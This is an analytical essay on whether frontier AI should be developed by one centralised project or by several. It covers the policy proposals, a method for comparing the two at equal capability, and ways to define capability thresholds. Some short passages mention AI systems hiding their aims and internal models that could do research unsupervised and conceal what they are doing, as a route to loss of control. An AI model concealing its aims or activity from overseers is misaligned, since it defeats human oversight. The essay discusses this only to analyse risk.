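# Comparing AI development by one project or by several at the same level of capability

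## The choice between one AI project and several

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a small number of competing organisations. In the United States these are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2024 officials, researchers and commentators have debated whether a single organisation should replace them. Some supporters expect one large project to beat China, and others think it would be easier to make safe. Some opponents fear what its leaders could do with that much power. The two arrangements are hard to compare because, on any given date, one may have produced more capable systems than the other.

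In this debate, an AI project is a private or public organisation that trains its own models at or near the frontier. The frontier means the most capable systems that exist at a given time, including those that developers keep for internal use. A government laboratory that trained a leading model would count as an AI project, but a firm that builds a product on somebody else's model does not.

### Compute, weights and AGI

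A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called the model weights. Training sets these weights in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, a program repeatedly runs the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, compares its predictions with what comes next, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages, called post-training or fine-tuning, adapt the model to particular uses, such as answering questions or writing software. The finished weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips, without paying to train it again. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are usually called "open-weight".

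Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The order lasted until January 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 100,000 such chips running without pause would need about twelve days. Only organisations with very large data centres can train at that scale. Raw compute is an imperfect guide to capability because better algorithms get more out of the same calculation. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to measure "effective compute", which counts those gains as extra compute.

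Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Most writers mean AI that can match people at every kind of mental work, but definitions vary considerably. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". The same sentence adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much stricter requirement. A system as good as a competent professional in every field would meet the first half of the definition but not the second. *An international project to develop AGI*, a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, also includes price. It requires the system to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of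 expertise. Two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may therefore expect different systems.

### What counts as centralisation

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) wrote *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* because they thought nobody had analysed the question in enough detail. They define centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one project does pre-training. They use "western" to mean mostly American. They treat Google DeepMind as effectively a US company because most of its data centres are in the US, and they assume that AGI will arrive too soon for a plausible developer to appear outside the United States and China.

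Much of what a government might do to AI companies falls outside this definition. Safety rules, security standards, licences for large training runs and government contracts all leave several projects in place. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to want a large part in AGI development for national security reasons, and point out that it could get one through defence contracting or public-private partnerships. In one of their better versions of a world with several projects, a central body must approve the training of any significantly more capable system. Conversely, they describe a single project that does only pre-training and safety testing, and must share its models with many private companies that fine-tune them and sell access. That would still be a centralised scenario, even though customers would see many competing brands.

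One reader objected, in the discussion under Hadshar and Davidson's note, that if a regulator decides who may train which models, when and by what methods, development is already centralised in all but name. Davidson kept to a narrower meaning of "centralised" because it ties the word to the worry about one organisation having sole control of a very powerful technology. The objection seems right about speed, because a regulator who can stop every training run sets the pace for all of them. It is less convincing about theft or power, where it matters how many organisations hold frontier weights and how many can sell access to them.

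A government could also create a single project without buying or formally merging companies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government used the act to claim the necessary computing power for its own project, nobody else could do a frontier training run. The other companies would still exist, but no longer as AI projects. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

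### Where the proposals came from

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the best-known call for a national effort in November 2024. The first recommendation in its report that year was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In particular, the Commission wanted the executive branch to have the authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted goods in the AI supply chain to receive a "DX" rating, a defence priority rating that moves orders to the front of the queue. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

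The recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AI" refers to companies in the plural and does not ask any of them to merge or close, so it was not a proposal for centralisation in Hadshar and Davidson's sense. Congress could have carried it out in full and left the same projects in place, with more funding and more urgency. People who cite it as a plan for a single project are reading in something the commissioners did not write.

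The plan's supporters mainly cited competition with China. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that China was racing towards AGI. As an example of what government and industry could do in partnership, he gave faster permits for data centres, which again falls short of a merger. OpenAI had asked for more government funding of AI the week before. Two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the plan in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which reported a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China and little intention to regulate.

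Critics have disputed both the premise that China is racing to build AGI and the analogy with the Manhattan Project. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to achieve AGI. If so, the Chinese government is not in the race that the commissioners wanted to win, although Chinese companies may have aims of their own. The commission's own researchers have since drawn attention to a different contest, warning in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's working paper *Two Loops* (2026) that China could use its manufacturing base to build advantages in AI even if American controls on training compute succeed. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Adam Thierer, in the R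 Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that each new information technology has prompted similar calls for central management or state ownership.

Other writers have considered a single project in the literal sense. Hastings-Woodhouse examined a US government project that would replace all private AGI development, and proposed seven safety features for it, including a board with binding authority and rules for pausing. She took no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. Forethought's proposal is for an international project. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter for the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would ban frontier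 training outside the project, with an initial threshold of 10^27 FLOP, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the development. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to make their systems behave as intended.

More recently, some on the left have supported the idea. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. But nationalising AI projects is different from centralising them. A government could own five projects and let them compete, or license a single private one and close the rest.

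### Companies and government in December 2026

The American projects are still separate. Several companies train models at or near the frontier, mostly with private money. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a projection of close to $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States this year. A public programme on the commission's model would join a building boom already under way.

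The government has nevertheless moved closer to the companies. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, the main developers agreed to admit outside evaluators to their laboratories, and several have promised computing power worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). President Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes in AI firms with people in the industry, though the Congressional Research Service found no published details as of July. In neighbouring industries, the Commerce Department has already put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel, and the government has taken a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives its holder a veto or other influence over major decisions.

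The most far-reaching proposal in Congress is a Senate bill, S. 4825, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would require certain AI companies to give a public fund half their equity, with voting rights and seats on their boards. It is harder to classify as centralised or not than any other current proposal. The companies would still do their own pre-training, so there would still be several projects, but one owner would hold half of each. That owner could probably use its votes to make supposed rivals slow down, share their research or stop competing. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

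Ordinary regulation has not got far either. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI. By October the heads of the leading developers were themselves asking for a slowdown and for regulation, but Baird (2026) judged in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president were far from agreeing on the government's role. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters gave a mandate to act on AI, but that it is not yet clear what form the action will take. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapse in January.

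If all the American companies merged into one project, there would still be at least two projects worldwide, unless China's fell well behind or joined under a treaty. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese developers offer open-weight models with near-frontier performance, backed by state policy and capital. The committee also attributes much of the apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, so it is hard to say how well these developers would do with less to copy.

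### What Hadshar and Davidson conclude

Hadshar and Davidson wanted to find out what would change if there were one western project instead of several, and what to aim for in the light of that. Four things recur in their note and in the replies to it:

- **Speed:** a single project could pool everyone's computing power and go faster, or lose time to bureaucracy and the lack of competition.
- **Theft:** the number of projects affects how many places an intruder can attack, how well each is defended, and how hard foreign governments try to steal the weights.
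- **Racing:** a merger would end most competition between American developers, but might make competition with China either milder or fiercer.
- **Concentration of power:** the leaders of a single project would hold more power than those of any one project among several.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody should be confident either way. Their best guess is that centralising is probably bad on balance, because it would concentrate power to an extreme degree and they doubt that its benefits would make up for that. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters much more than whether there is one project or several. They therefore recommend working to improve both arrangements rather than to bring about a merger.

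They argue that the choice is real because centralisation is not inevitable. They grant that the rising cost of training pushes towards fewer projects, but the market can support a second one as long as the revenues from AGI are more than double the cost of developing it. If one project threatened to pull far ahead of the others, it could be placed under outside oversight or required to sell the weights of its older models to competitors.

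Hadshar and Davidson's best guess relies on an estimate that many of their readers dispute. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, below 10 per cent. They also did not model how that risk trades off against the risk from concentrated power. As one reader replied under the note, who controls the leading project matters only if people, and not the AI, end up in control.

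## Comparing at the same capability instead of on the same date

Hadshar and Davidson's readers disputed their method as well as their estimates. In the first version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, from December 2024, the two wrote that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but the incentive to steal them would be stronger, and that they could not tell how these would balance out. A commenter asked why the incentive would be stronger. The most likely answer was that a single project has more resources than any one of several, so it builds more capable systems, which are more worth stealing. If so, Hadshar and Davidson had compared a more capable single project with several less capable ones at the same moment in time. But the commenter thought almost all the risks in their note depend much more on what the systems can do than on the year.

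The commenter proposed fixing "a rough capability profile" instead, meaning a description of what a system can do in several areas. The comparison is then between a single project when it reaches that profile and several projects when they reach it, perhaps later. This changes the answer on theft, because equally capable systems are equally worth stealing and a single project would probably guard its weights better. Having one project should therefore make theft less likely. The single project's earlier arrival still matters, but it is considered separately.

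Hadshar granted that her thinking was probably somewhat confused and that she had partly reasoned as the commenter guessed. She and Davidson still thought that centralising would itself make China try harder to steal the weights, even at equal capability. The commenter found that plausible but suggested calling it a "motivation" instead of an "incentive", because neither version of the argument appealed to China's rational self-interest. The current text of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* uses "motivation". Comparing at equal capability removes an incentive that comes from better systems, but not a reaction to the US government taking charge of AI development.

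Hadshar and Davidson had already measured by capability elsewhere in the note, where they treat the American lead over China as a length of time and argue that a longer lead would let the United States pause for longer between human-level and superhuman AI. The commenter had a similar but weaker doubt about their discussion of racing. Another reader, comparing theft from one project with theft from three, assumed that all of them had AGI of similar capability and mentioned only in passing that the single project would have reached that level sooner. That reader called this a bad assumption but worth making, because several projects can balance each other's power only if their capabilities are similar.

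### How far risk follows capability

The commenter's premise is easiest to defend for theft, where both sides of a dispute over Anthropic's safety policy tied the danger to what a model can do. The policy sets thresholds by capability, and one is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic held that the risks at this threshold do not depend on anybody stealing the model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. He argued that models past that point could greatly accelerate AI research because they are fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks, so the danger might rise a good deal if a hostile or less careful group obtained one.

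Hadshar and Davidson warn in their note that a single project might attract earlier attacks. One reader of the note preferred to ask how expensive an attack would be and how much harm it would do if it succeeded. The reader thought that stealing a model would do little harm if the model was neither dangerous in itself nor able to automate AI research. Hadshar agreed that an early theft might matter less for that reason, but she was not confident that strong security would be in place before models became dangerous, with or without centralisation.

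Her reply is a good reason to still consider the date. Two projects with identical systems may have had different amounts of time to prepare, and so may the people affected by those systems. The commenter claimed only that capability matters more than the date.

### Organisation effect and timing effect

The commenter gave no formula, but the proposal is easy to put into one. Let R(s, c, t) be the risk in scenario s when a project first reaches capability c, at date t. Write 1 for the scenario with one project and m for the scenario with several. Let t1 be the date at which the single project reaches c, and tm the date at which the first of the several does. Adding and subtracting the term R(1, c, tm) splits the difference between the scenarios into two parts:

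R(1, c, t1) − R(m, c, tm) = [R(1, c, tm) − R(m, c, tm)] + [R(1, c, t1) − R(1, c, tm)]

The left-hand bracket is the organisation effect, which compares one project with several at the same capability and on the same date. The right-hand bracket is the timing effect, which compares a single project that reaches that capability at t1 with one that reaches it at tm.

The term that appears in both brackets is the risk from a single project that reaches the capability level only on the date when several projects would have reached it, which happens in neither scenario. Much of the method's guesswork goes into estimating this term, because an analyst has to work out what the project would have done with the extra time and how the world around it would have changed.

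As an example with invented numbers, suppose that capability comes in whole levels, and that the risk is the chance that somebody steals weights of a given level within a year of a project first reaching that level. If there is only one project, it reaches level 2 in 2028, and the chance of theft is 33 per cent. If there are several, they are still at level 1 in 2028, and the chance that somebody steals weights from at least one of them is 20 per cent. They reach level 2 in 2029, when that chance is 40 per cent.

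| Chance of theft | Level 1 in 2028 | Level 2 in 2028 | Level 2 in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | – | 33% | 25% (imagined) |
| Several projects | 20% | 60% (imagined) | 40% |

The cells marked "imagined" describe cases that occur in neither scenario.

One project looks 13 points worse than several when they are compared in 2028 (33 − 20), but it is 7 points better when they are compared at level 2 (33 − 40). At level 2, having one project instead of several improves the result by 15 points (25 − 40), and reaching that level earlier worsens it by 8 points (33 − 25), which leaves the 7-point advantage.

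The 13-point figure is correct for 2028, but it is a poor guide to which arrangement is safer because it compares the chance of losing a level-2 model with the chance of losing a weaker one. The several projects have a level-2 model a year later, and they are more likely to lose it than the single project was to lose its own.

Someone who only wants to know which scenario is safer at level 2 needs only the −7 figure. The split is useful when a government can affect the two parts separately. In the example, a government that merged the projects and then held the merged project back until 2029 would get the full 15 points, as long as nobody abroad reached level 2 before then.

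The size of each part depends on the date chosen as the reference. The formula above uses tm, which is 2029 here. An analyst could equally use t1 and ask how several projects would have fared if they had reached level 2 in 2028. The table's assumed chance of theft in that case is 60 per cent, on the view that several smaller organisations would suffer more from losing a year of preparation. The organisation effect is then −27 points (33 − 60) and the timing effect is +20 (60 − 40). The total is still −7, but both parts are considerably larger than with tm.

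The two splits give the same result only if arriving early adds the same amount of risk in both scenarios. In the example, the 60 per cent would have to be 48 per cent. I don't see a neutral way to choose between the splits.

Using 2029 as the reference date compares one project with several when both have had until then to prepare, a year longer than if 2028 is used. An analyst can report both splits or average them (which gives −21 and +14 here), but an organisation effect is hard to interpret without its reference date.

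The formula still applies if the single project is slower. One reader replied to the commenter that the effect on timelines was unclear, because a single project could stop to investigate a worrying finding, such as early signs that a system was hiding its aims. The commenter agreed, and added that bureaucracy and the inefficiencies of very large organisations could also slow a single project, but still guessed that centralising would speed up development. If it slowed development instead, t1 would be later than tm, and the extra time for security would count in the single project's favour.

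Hadshar and Davidson describe a case of this kind in a footnote about power. Without centralisation, the United States might get so far ahead of China that it could dominate. A slower single project might leave China with a good deal of power too, which would make power less concentrated. They give this little weight because it depends on so many conditions. In the formula it is a timing effect, since the difference comes from China's progress during the delay and would be about the same for any number of American projects.

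Projects compared at the same capability can also differ in size. Hadshar imagined a government replacing three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000 to beat China. The reader who had asked about early attacks thought it more natural to hold total resources constant, so that a merger would leave less to protect. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they evaluate different policies. If the government would hire the extra 700 people, they belong in the centralised scenario. The added risk from a larger staff then counts towards the organisation effect, and any time the extra staff save counts towards the timing effect.

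### When the date is the better basis

Some questions depend on the date. The United States elects a president in November 2028, and the winner takes office in January 2029. In the invented example, the single project reaches level 2 under the current president, and the several projects probably reach it under the next one. One reader of the note stopped weighing the advantages of a national project because they expected the current administration to appoint someone who would neither understand nor care about the dangers. That judgement depends on who is in office, so the clearest way to examine it is to compare the scenarios on inauguration day.

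The same example shows why the choice of reference date can matter so much. Who is president makes a large difference if the government runs the only project, and probably a smaller one if several private companies develop AI. Changing the date therefore changes the risk by different amounts in the two scenarios.

Some decisions require a comparison on the same date. Governments negotiate treaties with what they have at the time, so an adviser who wants to know whether a merger would strengthen the American position at a summit in 2028 needs to know what each side would have in 2028. Budgets also run by the year. A committee deciding whether to pay for better security next year must know which models will exist then and who will hold them. It gains little from learning that one project would be safer than several at a level of capability that neither will reach within the budget period.

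Wars, pandemics and financial crises can also happen on dates that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that China blockaded Taiwan in 2028 for reasons unrelated to AI, cutting off much of the supply of advanced chips. When the blockade began, a single project would have reached level 2, but several projects would have reached only level 1. A comparison at equal capability would miss this difference. But Hadshar and Davidson suggest that centralising might provoke a blockade. In that case, the blockade would be a consequence of having one project and would count as part of the organisation effect.

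### If one scenario never reaches the level

A same-capability comparison assumes that both scenarios reach the chosen level. This is fairly safe for a level not far beyond today's systems, because any merger would start from what the companies have already built, but it is less safe for more distant levels. Thomas Larsen, who writes about AI forecasts, prefers to discuss milestones and the time between them instead of broad labels. His list in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* runs from automated coding, through the automation of all AI research and then of roughly the whole economy, to a thousandfold increase in the world's energy output. Few people could be confident that one project and several would both reach the last milestone.

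A single project might stop for good after a warning sign, or stall because of bureaucracy. Several projects might find that none of them could pay for the next training run. A comparison can account for this by multiplying the chance of reaching a level by the risk once it is reached. Suppose that the single project in the example has a 60 per cent chance of ever reaching level 2 and the several projects have a 95 per cent chance. The overall chance that somebody steals level-2 weights is then about 20 per cent with one project (0.60 × 33) and 38 per cent with several (0.95 × 40). The gap grows from 7 points to 18, and more than half of it comes from the single project's lower chance of reaching level 2.

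This calculation counts failure to reach the capability level as safe. That is reasonable when considering theft from American projects, but much less reasonable when considering the overall outcome, because people would lose whatever benefits the systems would have brought, and a Chinese project might reach the level alone.

Stopping also distorts the estimate of risk on arrival. A single project that halts at every sign of danger will tend to reach the level only where the systems turn out to be easy to control. Several competing projects may continue despite the same signs and reach it in the hard cases too. If an analyst compares only the cases in which each scenario arrives, the single project's systems will look safer partly because it stopped before arriving in the dangerous cases. Its willingness to stop would be a real advantage, but it works by lowering the chance of arrival.

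### If the path to the level matters

The expression R(s, c, t) gives the risk as a function of only the scenario, the capability level and the date, but the risk can also depend on how the projects reached that level. This is so even in the invented example, where the several projects have a 20 per cent chance of having their level-1 weights stolen in 2028. A thief who succeeded would start from level 1 and might be close behind them by 2029.

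An analyst can deal with this by averaging over the possible histories. If the chance of a dangerous race at level 2 were 30 per cent without an earlier theft and 60 per cent after one, the average for the several projects would be 36 per cent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60). The single project also passed through level 1, so its chance has to be averaged in the same way. The method still works, but it needs more estimates, and the existing ones were already rough.

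How fast a project reached the level also matters. Two projects might both reach level 2 in January 2029, one three months after level 1 and the other two years after. The slower project has had far longer to study systems nearly as capable as its newest. Larsen prefers to state the time between milestones, which helps here because each scenario can include that interval as a number. He warns that a label like "slow takeoff" easily brings in other assumptions, such as that the public has become aware of the danger or that AI systems are easier to align.

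The method is hardest to apply when the two scenarios produce different kinds of system. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that an international project should restrict the most dangerous capabilities and encourage the most helpful ones. Its author considers the ability to do AI research and development, including chip design, the most worrying. Existing proposals would usually put all frontier development under the project's control, which would hold back the helpful capabilities along with the dangerous ones.

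If a national project followed the same advice, its systems might match those of several competing companies in medicine or engineering but remain much worse at AI research, and the two would never have the same mix of abilities. An analyst who compared them at the same level of general usefulness would find the single project safer, largely because its systems lacked the dangerous ability to do AI research. To compare them at the same level of AI research ability, an analyst would have to wait for the single project to reach a level it was trying to avoid.

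## Choosing and defining the capability level

The capability threshold is the stated level at which an analyst compares the scenarios. The choice of threshold can determine the result of the comparison before anyone has estimated a risk.

A good threshold meets three conditions. First, crossing it makes the harm in question noticeably more likely or more serious. Second, somebody, preferably an outsider, can tell when a project has crossed it. Third, every scenario reaches it after the scenarios have diverged. If the leading American company has already passed a level, a project formed by a merger in 2027 would inherit the systems that passed it, so a comparison at that level would be useless for judging the merger.

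### Verbal definitions

Public debate mostly uses one-sentence definitions of AGI. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter from the American research organisation RAND, describes AGI as AI that "can perform any intellectual task humans can perform". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The best current systems arguably meet Stokes's definition already, but a system would fail RAND's if there were a single intellectual task that people can do and it cannot.

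Such definitions are easy to understand and cover every danger at once, but they are nearly useless for dating when the level is reached, because two informed people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) convened experts and members of Congress who expected the risks to emerge as systems get better at reasoning, and not to depend on one milestone.

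RAND has watched people try to act on a vague definition of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a crisis exercise called Two Moonshots, which is part of a series of two-hour tabletop exercises. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios. The players recommend a course of action to the US president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor guides the discussion. In the first turn, the players learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks for direct government support.

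The players had to judge whether either technical claim was true before responding to it. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how each defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

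The players brought their own definitions, so it is hard to know how much the definitions influenced their advice. Some players may have favoured a race from the start and found a definition to match. Assigning definitions at random would be a better test. Still, definitions also matter when choosing between one project and several, because an adviser who thinks AGI is a year away will probably rule out a merger that takes two years, whatever its merits.

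Stokes avoids dating AGI by stipulating it. He makes no judgement about whether or when it will emerge, and imagines a world where it is imminent or already exists. He then divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is on the cusp of it.
3. One country has it and the other does not.
4. Both countries have it.

The phases are defined by which countries have reached the level, regardless of the year. An analyst could therefore use them to compare how long one country would have AGI alone if America had one project and if it had five. But the scheme needs a recognisable moment when a country gets AGI. Stokes grants that the phases might blur together if no such moment exists or nobody can observe it, and he recommends that the US government develop a technically sophisticated way to track performance thresholds.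 He also argues that AGI brings a country power only if it does valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives, so a threshold for national power should probably include the cost of doing those tasks.

### Research milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers milestones in the automation of work. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both are clearly connected to danger, because a company that has automated its own research can move much faster than its overseers.

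The Automated Coder is a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's engineers would produce 100 units of work a month without AI, the AI would produce 120 without the engineers, and together they produce 400. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by 70 per cent.

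Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on who holds it. A government project with twice as many engineers might produce 200 units a month without AI, and would rather give up the same AI than lose the engineers. Two projects with identical systems could then fall on opposite sides of the threshold, which defeats the purpose of comparing them at equal capability. Companies are also unlikely to run the experiment that would settle the matter.

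TED-AI avoids this difficulty by measuring the system against human experts in general, but its wording varies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) bases its model of racing on the two milestones and describes the later one as an AI system that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Such a system could still be worse at negotiating than the best diplomats.

### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

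AI companies also set thresholds for particular dangers and plan stronger safeguards for systems that cross them. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that do this in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These thresholds fit the harm better than any others because the companies started from the harm when setting them.

A biological threshold concerns how much a system would help somebody make a weapon, which is hard to observe because nobody can ethically run the full test. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian report on Anthropic's revised policy, relays the company's explanation that the available biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one. Bengio and colleagues describe several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing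 could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such a threshold has two possible dates, the date when the company can no longer rule out the danger and the date, perhaps much later, when somebody demonstrates it. An analyst has to use the same one when comparing development by one project with development by several.

A threshold for cyberattack should specify a target as well as an ability, for instance breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI in their operations, so the harm has no clear starting point. Timing also matters more for cyberattack than for biological harm, since if the capability arrives later, defenders can use the extra months to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit.

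Automated AI research has the widest consequences, because a burst of progress would leave less time to deal with every other risk, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet Anthropic's current threshold. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which the company's models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at baseline. It must be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

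Anthropic can act on a doubling that it only expects. On 9 November 2026, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible, but an analyst who needs a single date for Anthropic could defend saying either that it has already met the threshold or that it has not yet done so.

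Another drawback of using a doubling to compare one project with several is that it measures a company against its own past. If one project had always been slow and another fast, both could double their pace while holding very different systems. A newly merged project would have no past pace, and its pace would jump anyway when it pooled everyone's chips and staff.

Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records changes since the previous report to the thresholds for both AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. The entry-level researcher standard that Greenblatt and Anthropic disagreed about comes from an older version of the policy.

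### Indices, task lengths and training compute

A benchmark index combines the results of many tests into one number. Anyone can test a released model, and an analyst can look up when two projects reached the same score. But a score has no fixed connection to any particular harm, and two models with the same score may differ in ability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem during eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including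 models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the second explanation is right, an analyst who matches companies by score will systematically misjudge which of them is ahead.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It is easier to interpret than an index, but it depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The first is almost eleven times the second, or about 3.4 doublings. Kokotajlo estimates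 that horizons double every four months. If both horizons grow at that rate, an analyst using 80 per cent success could date "a five-hour horizon" about fourteen months later than one using 50 per cent.

The link between a horizon and a milestone is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80 per cent horizon of three years, but he cut that to one year after seeing how good Claude Opus 4.6 was. At his doubling time, this change in judgement alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. METR also revised its measure in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this made the estimated rate of progress much higher.

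Scores also rise with spending, which is why Tom Cunningham of METR has surveyed ways to compare agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) as their budgets change. A merged project with the combined chips of several projects could spend more per task than any of its predecessors and score higher with the same model weights. A threshold based on test results should therefore include a budget.

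Training compute is a useful measure because a regulator can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, before the model exists and without relying on its behavior. Analysts can also count the models above a given figure to help estimate the number of projects. But compute has become a worse guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. An analyst watching only compute would therefore have missed a near-doubling in the pace of progress.

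### Different levels for theft, misuse and loss of control

No single threshold suits every danger, partly because the dangers come from different systems. Misuse comes mainly from systems that customers can use, with safeguards on, so the relevant level is what an unskilled person can get the system to do despite those safeguards. A model that can design a virus might exist inside a company for a year before anyone outside could ask it to do so.

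A model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist, and its safeguards hardly matter then, because a thief can usually train them away. The capability level that matters also depends on the thief. A criminal group with no model of its own would gain a great deal from stealing a system that a well-funded Chinese laboratory could match. A state already close to the frontier would probably want a model mainly for its ability to speed up AI research, as Greenblatt's argument about Anthropic's policy suggests.

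Loss of control can begin inside an AI company, long before it releases a model. When Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, it judged that harm was less likely to come from outside use than from its own internal use. The relevant capability level is therefore what the best internal system can do without supervision, including whether it can carry out AI research and whether it can hide what it is doing.

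These levels may be reached at different times. Companies were adding biological safeguards in 2025, more than a year before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Comparing one project with several only at the research threshold would therefore miss much of the period of biological risk, which would already have passed under several projects in both scenarios. RAND has run exercises on a narrower trigger of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Players can discuss that crisis without agreeing on what AGI is.

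### A point or an interval

Defining the capability level as a single point works well when a single event causes the harm. For example, if an intruder needs to copy the weights only once, the analyst can compare how secure the weights are in each scenario when they first exist.

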